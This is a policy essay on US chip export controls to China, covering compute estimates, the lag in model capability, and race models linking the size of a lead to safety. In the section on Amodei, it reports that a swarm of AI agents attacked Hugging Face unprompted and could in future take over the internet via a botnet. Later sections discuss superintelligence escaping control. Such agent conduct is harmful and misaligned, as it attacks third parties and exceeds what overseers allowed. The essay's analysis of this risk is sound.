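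ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to count everything, in H100-equivalents:

| Source of computing power | Estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

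That is about 14% of a world total of 20 million. Rented chips are the largest and least certain part of the estimate. ChinaTalk guessed a range for each known project, such as a ByteDance and Oracle cluster in Malaysia, then scaled up the result to account for undiscovered projects. A colleague who worked backwards from the needs of China's AI models also arrived at about 2.8 million, which lends the estimate some support, but ChinaTalk says it is confident only to within an order of magnitude.

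An older method counts only the large computing clusters that researchers know about. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) used this method and found that the United States had 75% of those clusters' computing power and China had 15%.

H100-equivalents can also mislead, because they measure raw speed. Epoch AI's newer index estimates how many requests from AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) a chip can handle at once. The Russian article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports that one Nvidia GB300 equals eight H200s on this index, a much bigger advantage than its raw speed suggests. In a test with a real model, though, the GB300 achieved only about half of what the index predicted. H100-equivalents can also understate China's computing power. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 0.15 of an H100 each, but ChinaTalk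 thinks an H20 may be better than an H100 at running finished models.

The gap is even wider between the largest sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s. That is 7% of the computing power of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

### What the controls keep out

Licence applications are the most direct evidence of unmet demand. Companies applied to ship 3.4 million chips to China in about half a year, roughly five times Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents.

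That comparison makes the controls look more effective than they were. The applications probably contained duplicates and padding, and they came after the smuggling, when demand had grown. The computing power of new AI chips sold worldwide doubles every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, so Chinese companies would have wanted far fewer chips when the smuggled ones were delivered.

It's also doubtful that the buyers could have paid. The Institute for Progress, which favours tighter controls, cites a reported price of $27,000 per H200 in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). At that price, 3.4 million chips would cost about $92 billion. Heffernan's *United States vs China* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs projected Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance would together spend about $102 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in all of 2026. Other companies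 applied too, but these four are among the largest buyers, and they also need to pay for buildings, electricity and Huawei's chips.

Beijing's own import limits would have stopped many of the chips anyway, so American approval of every application might have changed little.

Chinese companies had reportedly ordered two million H200s by January 2026, according to IFP, and these orders may be a better guide to Chinese demand. The chips would cost about $54 billion, close to the $50 billion that Huang said the Chinese market was worth.

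China's share of the world's AI chips gives another rough estimate of how much computing power the controls have kept out. Banyan Hill reports that China received about 18% of AI chips by number but less than 10% of the computing power, so the average chip there was about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. If Chinese companies had bought the same number of chips, but of average power, they would have had 18% of the world total of 20 million H100-equivalents, or 3.6 million. ChinaTalk counts only about 1.8 million inside China, so by this estimate the controls kept out about 1.8 million H100-equivalents.

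If China's share had been 26%, its share of Nvidia's revenue in 2021, the country would have had 5.2 million, and the controls would have kept out 3.4 million. This higher estimate is generous, because the world total includes chips that Google makes mainly for its own cloud, which Chinese companies couldn't have bought.

On these figures, China would have had two to three times as much computing power inside its borders without the controls. But Chinese companies also rent about a million H100-equivalents abroad, many of which they would presumably have bought if they could. Including those, they have 2.8 million, about a fifth to a half less than the 3.6 million to 5.2 million they might have had without the controls. Renting therefore seems to have undone much of what the controls achieved.

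The controls may have held China back less than its gap in computing power with the United States suggests, because smaller budgets could explain most of that gap. The five largest American cloud companies were due to spend about $764 billion in 2026, more than seven times as much as the four Chinese companies, and the American share of computing power is also about seven times China's. But the controls may be one reason the Chinese budgets are small, since a company that can't buy the chips it wants has less reason to build data centres for them. China has been under the controls since 2022, so the two explanations are very hard to separate.

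### How far Chinese models trail

Since 2023 every model at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, has been American. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months.

Government testers get similar results. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well models find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. It found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed like leading American models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Clark (2026) adds in *Import AI 465* that the gap is longer on exercises that require many steps in sequence.

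In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the leading American models at designing web pages and other user interfaces in tests by Arena, which asks people which of two answers they prefer. But UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model performed "significantly below" the newest American models on cyber tasks. Both results may be accurate, because users can easily judge web design by eye, while a cyberattack either succeeds or fails.

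Some comparisons make the gap look smaller than it is. The News International's *US China AI gap hits near zero, Stanford report shows* cites an American lead of just 2.7% in March 2026. The figure comes from Arena ratings of 1,503 and 1,464, which Heffernan gives. A percentage difference between such ratings means little, since the scale has no natural zero. On the usual formula for ratings of this kind, the 39-point difference means that people would prefer the American model's answer

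1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 56% of the time

That lead is small, but it measures only how much people like the answers, not how many months behind the Chinese model is or how well it would do on tasks that most users never try.

The cyber gap narrowed while the American share of new computing power was rising, so model capabilities don't closely track the supply of new chips from one year to the next. One reason is that developers keep using old chips. Until October 2023, the first version of the controls let Nvidia sell China the H800, which was almost as good as an H100. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on H800s. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025) attributes DeepSeek's success largely to this flaw in the first version.

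### Why a large gap in chips can mean a small gap in models

CSIS also cites estimates that the computing power behind AI models grows 4.6 times a year and that better algorithms make each unit of it three times as effective. Together they improve AI's effective computing power about 13.8 times a year. If a leader has *r* times as much as a follower, and both improve at this rate, the follower's lag is

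lag in months = 12 × ln(*r*) ÷ ln(13.8)

According to an IFP analysis cited by Heffernan, an American advantage of about 16 times in training compute would imply a lead of about 13 months. The actual lead was about 6.5 months, and IFP attributed the difference to distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a better model's answers.

The 16-fold advantage is larger than the seven-to-one ratio between the two countries' shares, which is possible because national totals include chips used for many other jobs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* argues that most of the world's AI computing power probably doesn't go to the leading developers.

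The same formula implies that the controls have added only about one to three months to China's lag, if they cut its usable computing power by between a fifth and a half, as estimated above. If Chinese companies couldn't rent chips abroad, the controls would add three to five months. These figures assume that developers would have used the extra computing power in the same proportions as now, so they are only rough.

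Chinese developers have also learned to use less computing power. Many of their models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only part of the model works on each piece of text. The Chinese delivery company Meituan trained one called LongCat 2.0, which has 1.6 trillion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) but uses about 48 billion of them at a time. A standard approximation for the number of calculations in training is six times the active parameters times the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data:

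6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵

Training would have taken 33 times as many calculations if the model had used all its parameters on every token, according to *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026). American companies can also use designs that run only some parameters on each token, but they usually put the saved computation into larger or better models.

Ideas also spread from leading companies to their rivals. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes researchers gossiping, changing jobs and reconstructing methods from public information. Rivals benefit even from just knowing that something is possible, because they don't have to use their own chips to find out.

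Distillation is a more direct route, and it could explain Kimi K3's uneven results. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be why the model is weak on difficult cyberattacks. A developer can copy a skill only if the better model displays it often, and American companies restrict what their models will do on cyberattacks. China's embassy has said that accusations that Moonshot distilled American models are entirely unfounded.

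The online essay *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* argues that followers catch up even faster than this, because the computing power needed to match an existing capability falls 60-fold each year. With 60 instead of three in the formula, a 16-fold advantage would give a lag of only about six months, close to the lag that testers find. Commenters on the essay think 60 is too high, though one also thinks three is too low. If the true number is near 60, keeping chips out of China delays its models by less than the one to three months estimated above.

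Anthropic draws the opposite conclusion. It argues that a lack of computing power limits Chinese developers, who have stayed close only through distillation and loopholes in the controls, and that stopping distillation and closing the loopholes could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic competes with these developers, so it would benefit from the policy. A 24-month lead looks optimistic, since it would need a roughly 190-fold advantage on the formula above. A 12-month lead would need a roughly 14-fold advantage, which is less than IFP's estimate of the present one, so it seems achievable if distillation can be stopped.

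### Experiments, users and AI-assisted research

Most of the computing power used to develop a model isn't visible in the finished product. Developers test many designs on smaller models before they train a large one, and Cunningham estimates that the final run may use a fifth or less of a project's total computing power. He calculates that 50,000 of Huawei's new Ascend 950DT chips would take about 49 days to complete a training run the size of Kimi K3's, while 50,000 GB300s could theoretically finish in about five. A company with the slower chips can still build the model, but it can test far fewer ideas along the way.

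DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has long wanted more chips for this purpose. In a 2023 interview quoted by CSIS, he said of his hedge fund, "We always wanted to carry out larger-scale experiments." According to a leaked transcript of a private meeting in July 2026, he told investors that DeepSeek had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he considered equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Colossus 2 has far more computing power than that, though DeepSeek also has other chips.

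Meituan trained LongCat on more than 50,000 Chinese-made chips and said that memory was the main bottleneck. The model works but ranks well below the leading ones. According to Cunningham, DeepSeek and Moonshot still seem to keep their Nvidia chips for their most important training runs. A list of projects these companies gave up for lack of chips would be much better evidence, but none of them has published one.

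Running models for users also takes chips. Cunningham estimates that customers of DeepSeek's paid services use 3–10 trillion tokens a day, not counting its free chatbot. DeepSeek's Huawei chips could process perhaps 11–17 trillion a day if most customers used a smaller model, but only 3.1–4.8 trillion with its largest one. DeepSeek could therefore serve its paying customers, but it might struggle to give all of them its best model.

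The chip shortage may also reduce Chinese companies' revenue. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. Lower prices probably explain part of the difference. But a company without enough chips to serve more customers can't earn the money to buy more chips, including smuggled ones.

Computing power could matter more if AI takes over AI research. Software agents already write code and run experiments, and each one needs chips. A country with ten times the chips could run roughly ten times as many agents, and a follower would find it harder to make up the difference with clever staff. IFP cites OpenAI and Anthropic leaders who expect AI research to be fully automated by 2028, but also notes that Epoch AI's tests showed no recent acceleration in AI progress as of August 2026. The lag formula assumes both sides improve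 at the same rate, so it would understate the value of extra chips if research speeds up most where chips are plentiful.

### When chips for China mean fewer for American buyers

Selling chips to China can also reduce the number available in the United States. BIS's January 2026 rule is meant to prevent this, but it doesn't explain how to tell whether a sale would reduce US supply. IFP distinguishes chips already in stock from chips Nvidia has yet to make.

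It found only weak evidence of harm for chips in stock. Nvidia had about 700,000 unsold H200s in late 2025, and sales of H100s and H200s had fallen from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. Most American buyers wanted newer chips, but some might have bought H200s at the $27,000 price offered to China, since online prices in the United States were $30,000–34,000. H200 rental prices also rose from about $3.20 to $4.00 an hour during 2025, so the chips were still useful.

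For new chips, IFP found strong evidence of harm. An H200 needs the same kind of high-bandwidth memory as a B200, and memory suppliers had sold all they could make in 2026. Each H200 uses six stacks of it and each B200 uses eight. Making 100,000 H200s for China could therefore delay

100,000 × 6 ÷ 8 = 75,000 B200s

Measured by TPP, Americans would lose about 1.7 times as much computing power as China gained:

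(75,000 × 36,000) ÷ (100,000 × 15,832) ≈ 1.7

This is an upper limit, because it assumes that memory makers can't increase their output. But Nvidia reportedly moved factory capacity from H200s to its newer Vera Rubin chips in March 2026, after making about 250,000 H200s for China, so the two chips seem to compete for capacity.

BIS approved licences for about 880,000 chips. That is more than Nvidia's original stock, even after subtracting AMD's share, which IFP's calculations suggest should be small. Filling all the licences would probably have required new production, which the rule was supposed to prevent if it took capacity from Americans. If making the H200s held up in Hong Kong left Americans with less computing power, nobody has yet benefited from that loss.

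Repeal would make each sale to China less wasteful, because Nvidia could sell B200s there directly and China would gain about as much computing power as Americans lost. But it could also allow many more sales, because the licence conditions that put American customers first would disappear unless Congress kept them in another law. Sales to China should take less computing power from Americans once suppliers catch up with demand, though two of the three main memory makers don't expect mass production from their new factories until at least 2027.

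### What larger sales would do to the American lead

In the best-known scenario, McGuire's, China buys three million H200s in 2026. McGuire argues that they could let China build some of the world's largest AI data centres and compete with American companies abroad. IFP calculated that one million H200s, about the most it thought the January rule could allow, would supply four times the computing power China could manufacture in 2026. IFP's forecast of Chinese output now looks too low, since a million H200s would roughly equal Huawei's expected output this year.

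The lag formula turns these sales into months, starting from ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million H100-equivalents:

| Change | China's new total | Effect on its lag |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies lose all rented chips | 1.8 million | about 2 months longer |
| They buy 1 million H200s | 3.8 million | about 1.5 months shorter |
| They buy 3 million H200s | 5.8 million | about 3 months shorter |

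These estimates leave out any chips that American buyers lose, and such losses would shorten the lag further. They also assume that China uses the usual share of its extra chips for training, but Beijing wants to reserve its imported H200s for that purpose. If it did, even modest sales could help Chinese models more than the table shows.

AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that the American advantage in chips would matter most if AI soon begins to speed up its own development. The group agrees that China will be in a strong position if this happens only in the 2030s, with plentiful electricity and more time to build its own chip factories. Controls that delay Chinese models by a few months would therefore matter more in the next few years than later, when China may be able to make the missing chips itself.

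## How the size of a lead affects safety

Many supporters of the controls hope that a longer American lead will make AI safer and America stronger. A company seven months ahead of its nearest rival can spend three months checking a new model for dangerous behaviour and still release it first. A company two weeks ahead would lose its lead by doing the same, so it may skip the checks.

Critics answer that the controls also make China more hostile, and that a hostile rival will take bigger risks to avoid losing. A simple model from 2013 shows how the two effects combine.

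### A model of a race between two developers

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine teams competing to build the first powerful AI, each of which can go faster by skimping on safety. If there are two teams and each knows the other's abilities, the outcome depends on three quantities:

- The safety level, *s*, runs from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). It is also the probability that the winner's AI works as intended. If it doesn't, it causes a disaster.
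- The lead, Δ, is the difference between the two teams' capabilities. Each team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the higher score builds its AI first. With a lead of 0.2, the follower can draw level only by setting its safety 0.2 lower than the leader's.
- Enmity, *e*, is how much a team minds the other winning. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if the other team's AI succeeds. When *e* is 0 it doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1 it minds losing as much as a disaster.

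Suppose the leader has chosen a safety level *s*. If the follower accepts defeat, it can expect

*s* × (1 − *e*)

To win, it would have to lower its own safety to just under *s* − Δ. Success would then be worth 1 to it, so it could expect almost

*s* − Δ

The follower therefore accepts defeat if *s* × (1 − *e*) is at least as large as *s* − Δ, which simplifies to

*s* ≤ Δ ÷ *e*

The leader chooses the highest safety level at which it still wins, which is *s* = Δ ÷ *e*, up to a maximum of 1. A more hostile follower will accept a greater risk of disaster to win, so the leader has to take fewer precautions to stay ahead.

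For example, if the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. The follower could win only by choosing a level below 0.2, which would be worth no more to it than losing (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2). If the leader chose 0.5 instead, the follower could win with a level just under 0.3, which is better than the 0.25 it would get by losing.

The table applies the formula to export controls, using invented numbers.

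| | Lead | Enmity | Safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 60% |
| Controls that work | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Controls that leak badly | 0.22 | 0.6 | 0.37 | 63% |
| Controls that leak completely | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.33 | 67% |

The bottom row is the argument for repeal. China resents the controls but gets the chips anyway, so the lead stays the same, hostility grows, and the race becomes more dangerous than it would have been without controls.

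In general, controls make the race safer if they increase the lead by a larger percentage than they increase enmity. In this example enmity rises by 20%, so the lead has to grow from 0.2 to more than 0.24. Controls that would raise it to 0.3 if nobody evaded them must therefore achieve more than 40% of that increase.

Repeal brings the safety level back to 0.4 only if enmity falls back to 0.5. If China stayed as hostile as it was under the controls, repealing the badly leaking controls would lower the safety level from 0.37 to 0.33. A leaky control can therefore be worth keeping even if adopting it was a mistake.

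China now lags by about seven months, and the controls seem to account for one to three of those months, so they may have increased the American lead by between 17% and 75%. If the lead in the model grows in proportion to the lead in months, the controls have made the race safer unless they raised enmity by a larger percentage. Nobody has measured enmity on this scale, and it isn't clear how to do so.

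### American companies also race each other

When there are more than two teams, the leader's safety level depends on its distance from whichever team is second, and that team may well be American. Suppose an American company leads its nearest Chinese rival by 0.3 and its nearest American rival by only 0.05. Suppose also that enmity is 0.6 between the American and Chinese companies but only 0.2 between the two American ones (the original model uses one level for everyone). The leader could afford a safety level of 0.5 against the Chinese company, but only

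0.05 ÷ 0.2 = 0.25

against the American one, so it has to choose 0.25. It would choose the same level if the controls disappeared and its lead over the Chinese company shrank to 0.2. The controls would then have no effect on safety at all.

This seems close to the real situation. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes the American AI companies as being in "an outright race to win market share and attract investor cash". Keeping chips from China does not slow that race. The US government could impose the same safety rules on all the companies, so that none would fall behind an American rival by following them. A longer lead over China might make Congress more willing to impose such rules, but export controls alone do not put them in place.

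Controls could also make a race safer by reducing the number of competitors. Armstrong and colleagues find that, when teams know each other's capabilities, each additional team increases the danger, because the top two are likely to be closer together. If they draw capabilities at random from a range as wide as the level of enmity, the average chance of disaster is

1 − 1 ÷ (number of teams + 1)

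or 67% with two teams and 83% with five. The online essay *Export Controls Are AI Safety* makes a similar argument in plain words: it's safer if fewer people control powerful AI, and chip controls limit how many do. But the controls haven't forced China's leading developers out of the race. A chip shortage probably eliminates weaker companies first, and these matter less in the model because they were never close to winning.

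### Whether a leader would choose caution

In the model, the leader gains nothing by winning early or by a wide margin, so it uses its whole lead to improve safety. A real company might instead use the lead to sell more products, and a real government might use it to seek military dominance.

Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that many officials and companies believe an extra month of speed does more for national security than any safety rule could. President Trump has opposed slowing down, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins" (quoted in Kumari 2026, *AI slow down*). Someone who believes this would probably respond to a longer lead by trying to extend it.

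Abiri thinks giving up safety for speed is a bad trade because AI capabilities spread within months, so a country soon loses the advantage it gained. As evidence, Abiri cites the performance gap between American and Chinese models, which fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Such percentages are a poor measure of a lead, and American models have stayed ahead. But American companies were advancing as fast as they could during that time, so the record doesn't show how much of the lead would survive a pause.

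### Luck and information

In the original model the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. In their version, if one side's score is higher by *d*, its chance of winning is

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*m* × *d*))

where *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race, or how reliably a small advantage leads to victory. With an advantage of 0.1, a side wins about 52% of the time if *m* is 1, 65% if *m* is 6, and 99% if *m* is 50. As *m* grows without limit, the leader's safety level approaches Δ ÷ *e*, the result in the original model.

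More decisive races are usually more dangerous, since developers are tempted to cut corners only if doing so is likely to win them the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists on all sides were still publishing important results. Once the path to a bomb became clear, the Americans worked in secret and spent much more on speed. The AI race today looks fairly decisive, because developers can improve their models quite predictably by using more chips, so the simple formula may be roughly right.

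Armstrong and colleagues found that a race is safest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare a race in which each side knows only its own capability with one in which both capabilities are public. When capabilities are public, the sides compete less if they are far apart but cut safety drastically if they are close. Public information makes the race more dangerous overall only when decisiveness is high (above about 6 in their main example, where enmity is 0.9).

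Their historical cases show how mistaken beliefs about a rival can speed up a race. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, partly because Soviet leaders exaggerated, and the United States hurried to build its own. When the United States discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviets had four. Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. These cases fit the model but don't test it, because the researchers chose them as illustrations.

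Leaky controls could cause the same kind of mistake. Test results show roughly how good China's released models are, but smuggling and renting hide how many chips its developers have to build the next ones. If the American government believed the highest estimates of China's computing power, it might press its companies to hurry when they didn't need to. Legal sales would leave better records, which is a modest argument for licensing or repeal.

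### What the follower does

In the original model only the winner can cause a disaster, but a Chinese company in second place could also build a dangerous AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore consider a race in which the loser's precautions matter too. Both sides then become less careful, because each bears the full burden of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit. For example, if the two sides' precautions matter equally, enmity is 0.5 and neither side knows its own capability, both choose safety levels a quarter lower than in the original model.

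The follower is also less careful than the leader. In the version of the model without luck, its safety level is (1 − *e*) times the leader's. With the earlier numbers, the follower chooses 0.2 without controls (0.5 times the leader's 0.4) and still 0.2 with controls that work (0.4 times the leader's 0.5). In this example, even successful controls make only the leader more careful. If the controls leak completely, the follower's level falls to 0.13.

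In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) also look at when a follower would take safety risks to get ahead. If the two sides are only moderately hostile, or if the follower isn't very capable, it won't use a risky technology until it has caught up. If hostility is high and the follower is close behind, it cuts corners on safety in the hope of taking the lead. By this account, the worst controls would anger China while leaving it close behind, which critics accuse the current ones of doing.

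A longer lead over a very hostile rival may not make the race safer. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a 2021 model by Stafford and others in which a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. This contradicts the Δ ÷ *e* formula, in which a longer lead never makes the race more dangerous.

### Amodei's call to slow down

In September 2026 the head of Anthropic argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that American companies should use some of their lead to be more careful. He writes that developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up, but he doesn't want them to stop training models.

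Amodei gives two reasons. He says AI has advanced much faster since about the summer because it increasingly helps build the next generation of AI. He was also alarmed when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. He worries that in six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

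His plan has three steps. First, each company would give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, which Anthropic has promised to do. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments because some coordination is legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The second step addresses the race between American companies, which a lead over China can't address.

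Amodei says that the United States can slow down without losing its lead. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, he wants democracies to keep that lead "as large as possible" by refusing to sell China advanced chips, cracking down on smuggling and preventing unauthorised distillation. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also supports restrictions on chipmaking equipment. He treats the controls as a way to be cautious without falling behind, which is also their role in the Δ ÷ *e* model.

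Amodei thinks "even an extra year or two" before models become critically capable would greatly reduce the risk. But if Chinese developers continued at the same speed, they would close the seven-month American lead well before the end of a one-year pause.

Chinese developers might not be able to continue at the same speed, however, because they rely partly on learning from American models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* suggests that if American companies kept each new model private for an extra six months, Chinese developers would also wait about six months longer to learn from it, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on American companies' computing power would shorten their lead more. If they gave up half of their computing power, their lead would shrink by about three months, according to the lag formula in the previous section.

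In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States has a large enough lead to slow down because it has about nine times as much computing power as China. He considers the failure of export controls as one way this could change.

Ordinary safety rules would reduce the American lead much less than a slowdown would. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would affect the race by perhaps 1–2%. If that meant a 2% loss of computing power, the lead would shrink by about three days under the lag formula. American companies could therefore take these precautions with or without chip controls. A longer lead matters more for the kind of slowdown Amodei wants.

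Amodei's aims of keeping the lead as large as possible and using it to proceed more cautiously also conflict to some extent, because caution shortens the lead unless Chinese developers slow down too. Karpf adds that Anthropic is currently winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public, which gives it an interest in who sets the pace. That interest is a reason to want someone else to set the rules, but it doesn't show that Amodei is wrong about the danger.

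In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react if America gained an overwhelming advantage.

### Why racing for a decisive lead may defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that China might react by attacking. They consider a race to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks. People who want America to win this race usually assume that ASI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and conclude that, if they are true, racing is extremely dangerous.

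If American ASI could disable China's nuclear weapons, China would have a strong reason to sabotage or bomb American data centres before the project was finished. The United States could avoid this danger only in one of three ways:

- China might not realise how important ASI is. But then China wouldn't be racing, and America would have no need to race either.
- America might hide its progress. This is unlikely to work, because such a large project would need conspicuous amounts of electricity and equipment, and spies could probably get inside it.
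- China might believe it had a good chance of winning. But then the race would have to be very close, and neither side would have time to spare for safety.

A lead long enough to allow caution could therefore be long enough to start a war. The Δ ÷ *e* model leaves out this danger because its follower can respond only by working less safely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which builds on this argument, adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. That war could also cut off America's own supply of Nvidia chips.

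Katzke and Futerman describe two further dangers for a country that avoids war. ASI would give a decisive advantage only if it improved so quickly that no rival could catch up, which would leave very little time to learn how to control it. And if people did control it, the few in charge could dominate the United States as well as China, and destroy the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

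They conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", in which each country prefers to hold back if it believes the other will. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country that thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p* should do the same if

10*p* > 2*p* + (1 − *p*)

which is true whenever *p* is above about 11%. That makes restraint look easy, but the result depends heavily on the invented payoffs. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, *p* would have to be above 50%, and if it were worth more than 10, each country would race whatever it expected the other to do. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

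Katzke and Futerman give an example of how a rational government could still race. Suppose the United States believes its own ASI has a 10% chance of escaping control. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build ASI, which it considers as bad as losing control of its own. The United States will then build ASI despite the risk to everyone, including itself.

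Their argument isn't a case for repeal. They say that a country can seek a general technological advantage without racing to ASI, and chip controls could serve either purpose. A seven-month lead in today's models is probably far from decisive, since armies take years to adopt new technology, and the one to three months that the controls seem to have added wouldn't change that. The argument is a stronger objection to the 12- to 24-month lead that Anthropic hopes for, particularly if AI begins to automate its own development, because even a few months could then be decisive. American developers could use that time for vital safety work, but Beijing could also decide that it had to act before the time ran out.

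## Whether controls provoke China to race

Washington describes the controls as a defence, but Chinese leaders may see them as an attempt to hold their country down and respond by racing harder. The controls would then increase the hostility that makes a race more dangerous. It is hard to tell how much this has happened, because China had ambitious AI plans long before BIS announced the controls in October 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the announcement. Much of what China has done since could be a response to either the controls or ChatGPT.

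### The security dilemma

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains how two states that both want peace can end up threatening each other. Many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe, and those states respond in kind. Before the First World War, for example, Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping. The same navy could cut off Germany's trade and seize its colonies, so Germany had reason to fear it whatever Britain intended.

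Suspicion alone can start the competition. In Jervis's story, hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts. Each prefers stag to rabbit but will chase a rabbit if he thinks another hunter is about to. In the earlier trust dilemma, if racing alone is worth almost as much as mutual restraint (9 against 10), China should hold back only if it thinks America is more than 50% likely to do the same. If a chip ban lowers Chinese leaders' estimate of that likelihood from 60% to 40%, they will race even though their preferences haven't changed.

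A ban could provoke China to race by showing how much Washington cares about staying ahead. In September 2022, three weeks before the controls, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. A Chinese official who had seen AI as one useful industry among many might have concluded that AI would determine which country became dominant.

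According to Jervis, the security dilemma almost disappears if states can tell defensive measures from offensive ones. Forts are clearly defensive because they can stop an army but can't invade. A chip ban can't be used to invade either, but unlike a fort, it works by weakening the other side. BIS cited weapons design and mass surveillance as its reasons for the rule, but the rule also covers the chips that run chatbots and shopping apps. Beijing therefore can't easily tell whether Washington wants to limit China's army or its whole economy.

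Jervis also describes two ways to misread a rival. In the first, leaders assume that the rival knows they are peaceful, so they take any objection as proof of its bad intentions. In 1949, for example, Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed with a senator who suggested that only a would-be aggressor need fear the NATO treaty. In the second, leaders treat an aggressor as if it had only limited grievances, as Britain did with Hitler in the 1930s. Americans could make the first mistake by treating every Chinese countermeasure as aggression, and the second by explaining China's whole AI programme as a response to fear.

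### The charge that the controls are hostile

Some people who worry about AI risk call the controls a declaration of hostility. They also argue that the controls make the two economies less dependent on each other, which leaves each country with less to lose from a race.

The pseudonymous forum writer alesziegler makes a fuller version of the case in *alesziegler's Quick takes*. If superintelligence may be close, the two countries need to pause AI development together. That requires trust, which hostile steps in AI itself damage most. Chinese leaders are also likely to take a technology ban personally. Their official history teaches that foreign powers exploited China between the First Opium War and 1949 because it was technologically backward, and they are determined not to let that happen again.

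alesziegler has a different objection, which applies if superintelligence is a long way off. Governments usually reserve sweeping trade restrictions for outcasts such as Russia, and the fear of becoming an outcast discourages countries from starting wars. China now faces some of those restrictions without having invaded anyone, so it has less to lose by starting a war. Defenders of the controls reply that countries often refuse to sell rivals fighter jets or rocket parts. alesziegler thinks chips are more like steel or oil, which armies need but civilians use far more. The argument about deterring war seems stretched, since China still has an enormous amount of other trade to lose, and alesziegler admits to having little confidence in the argument.

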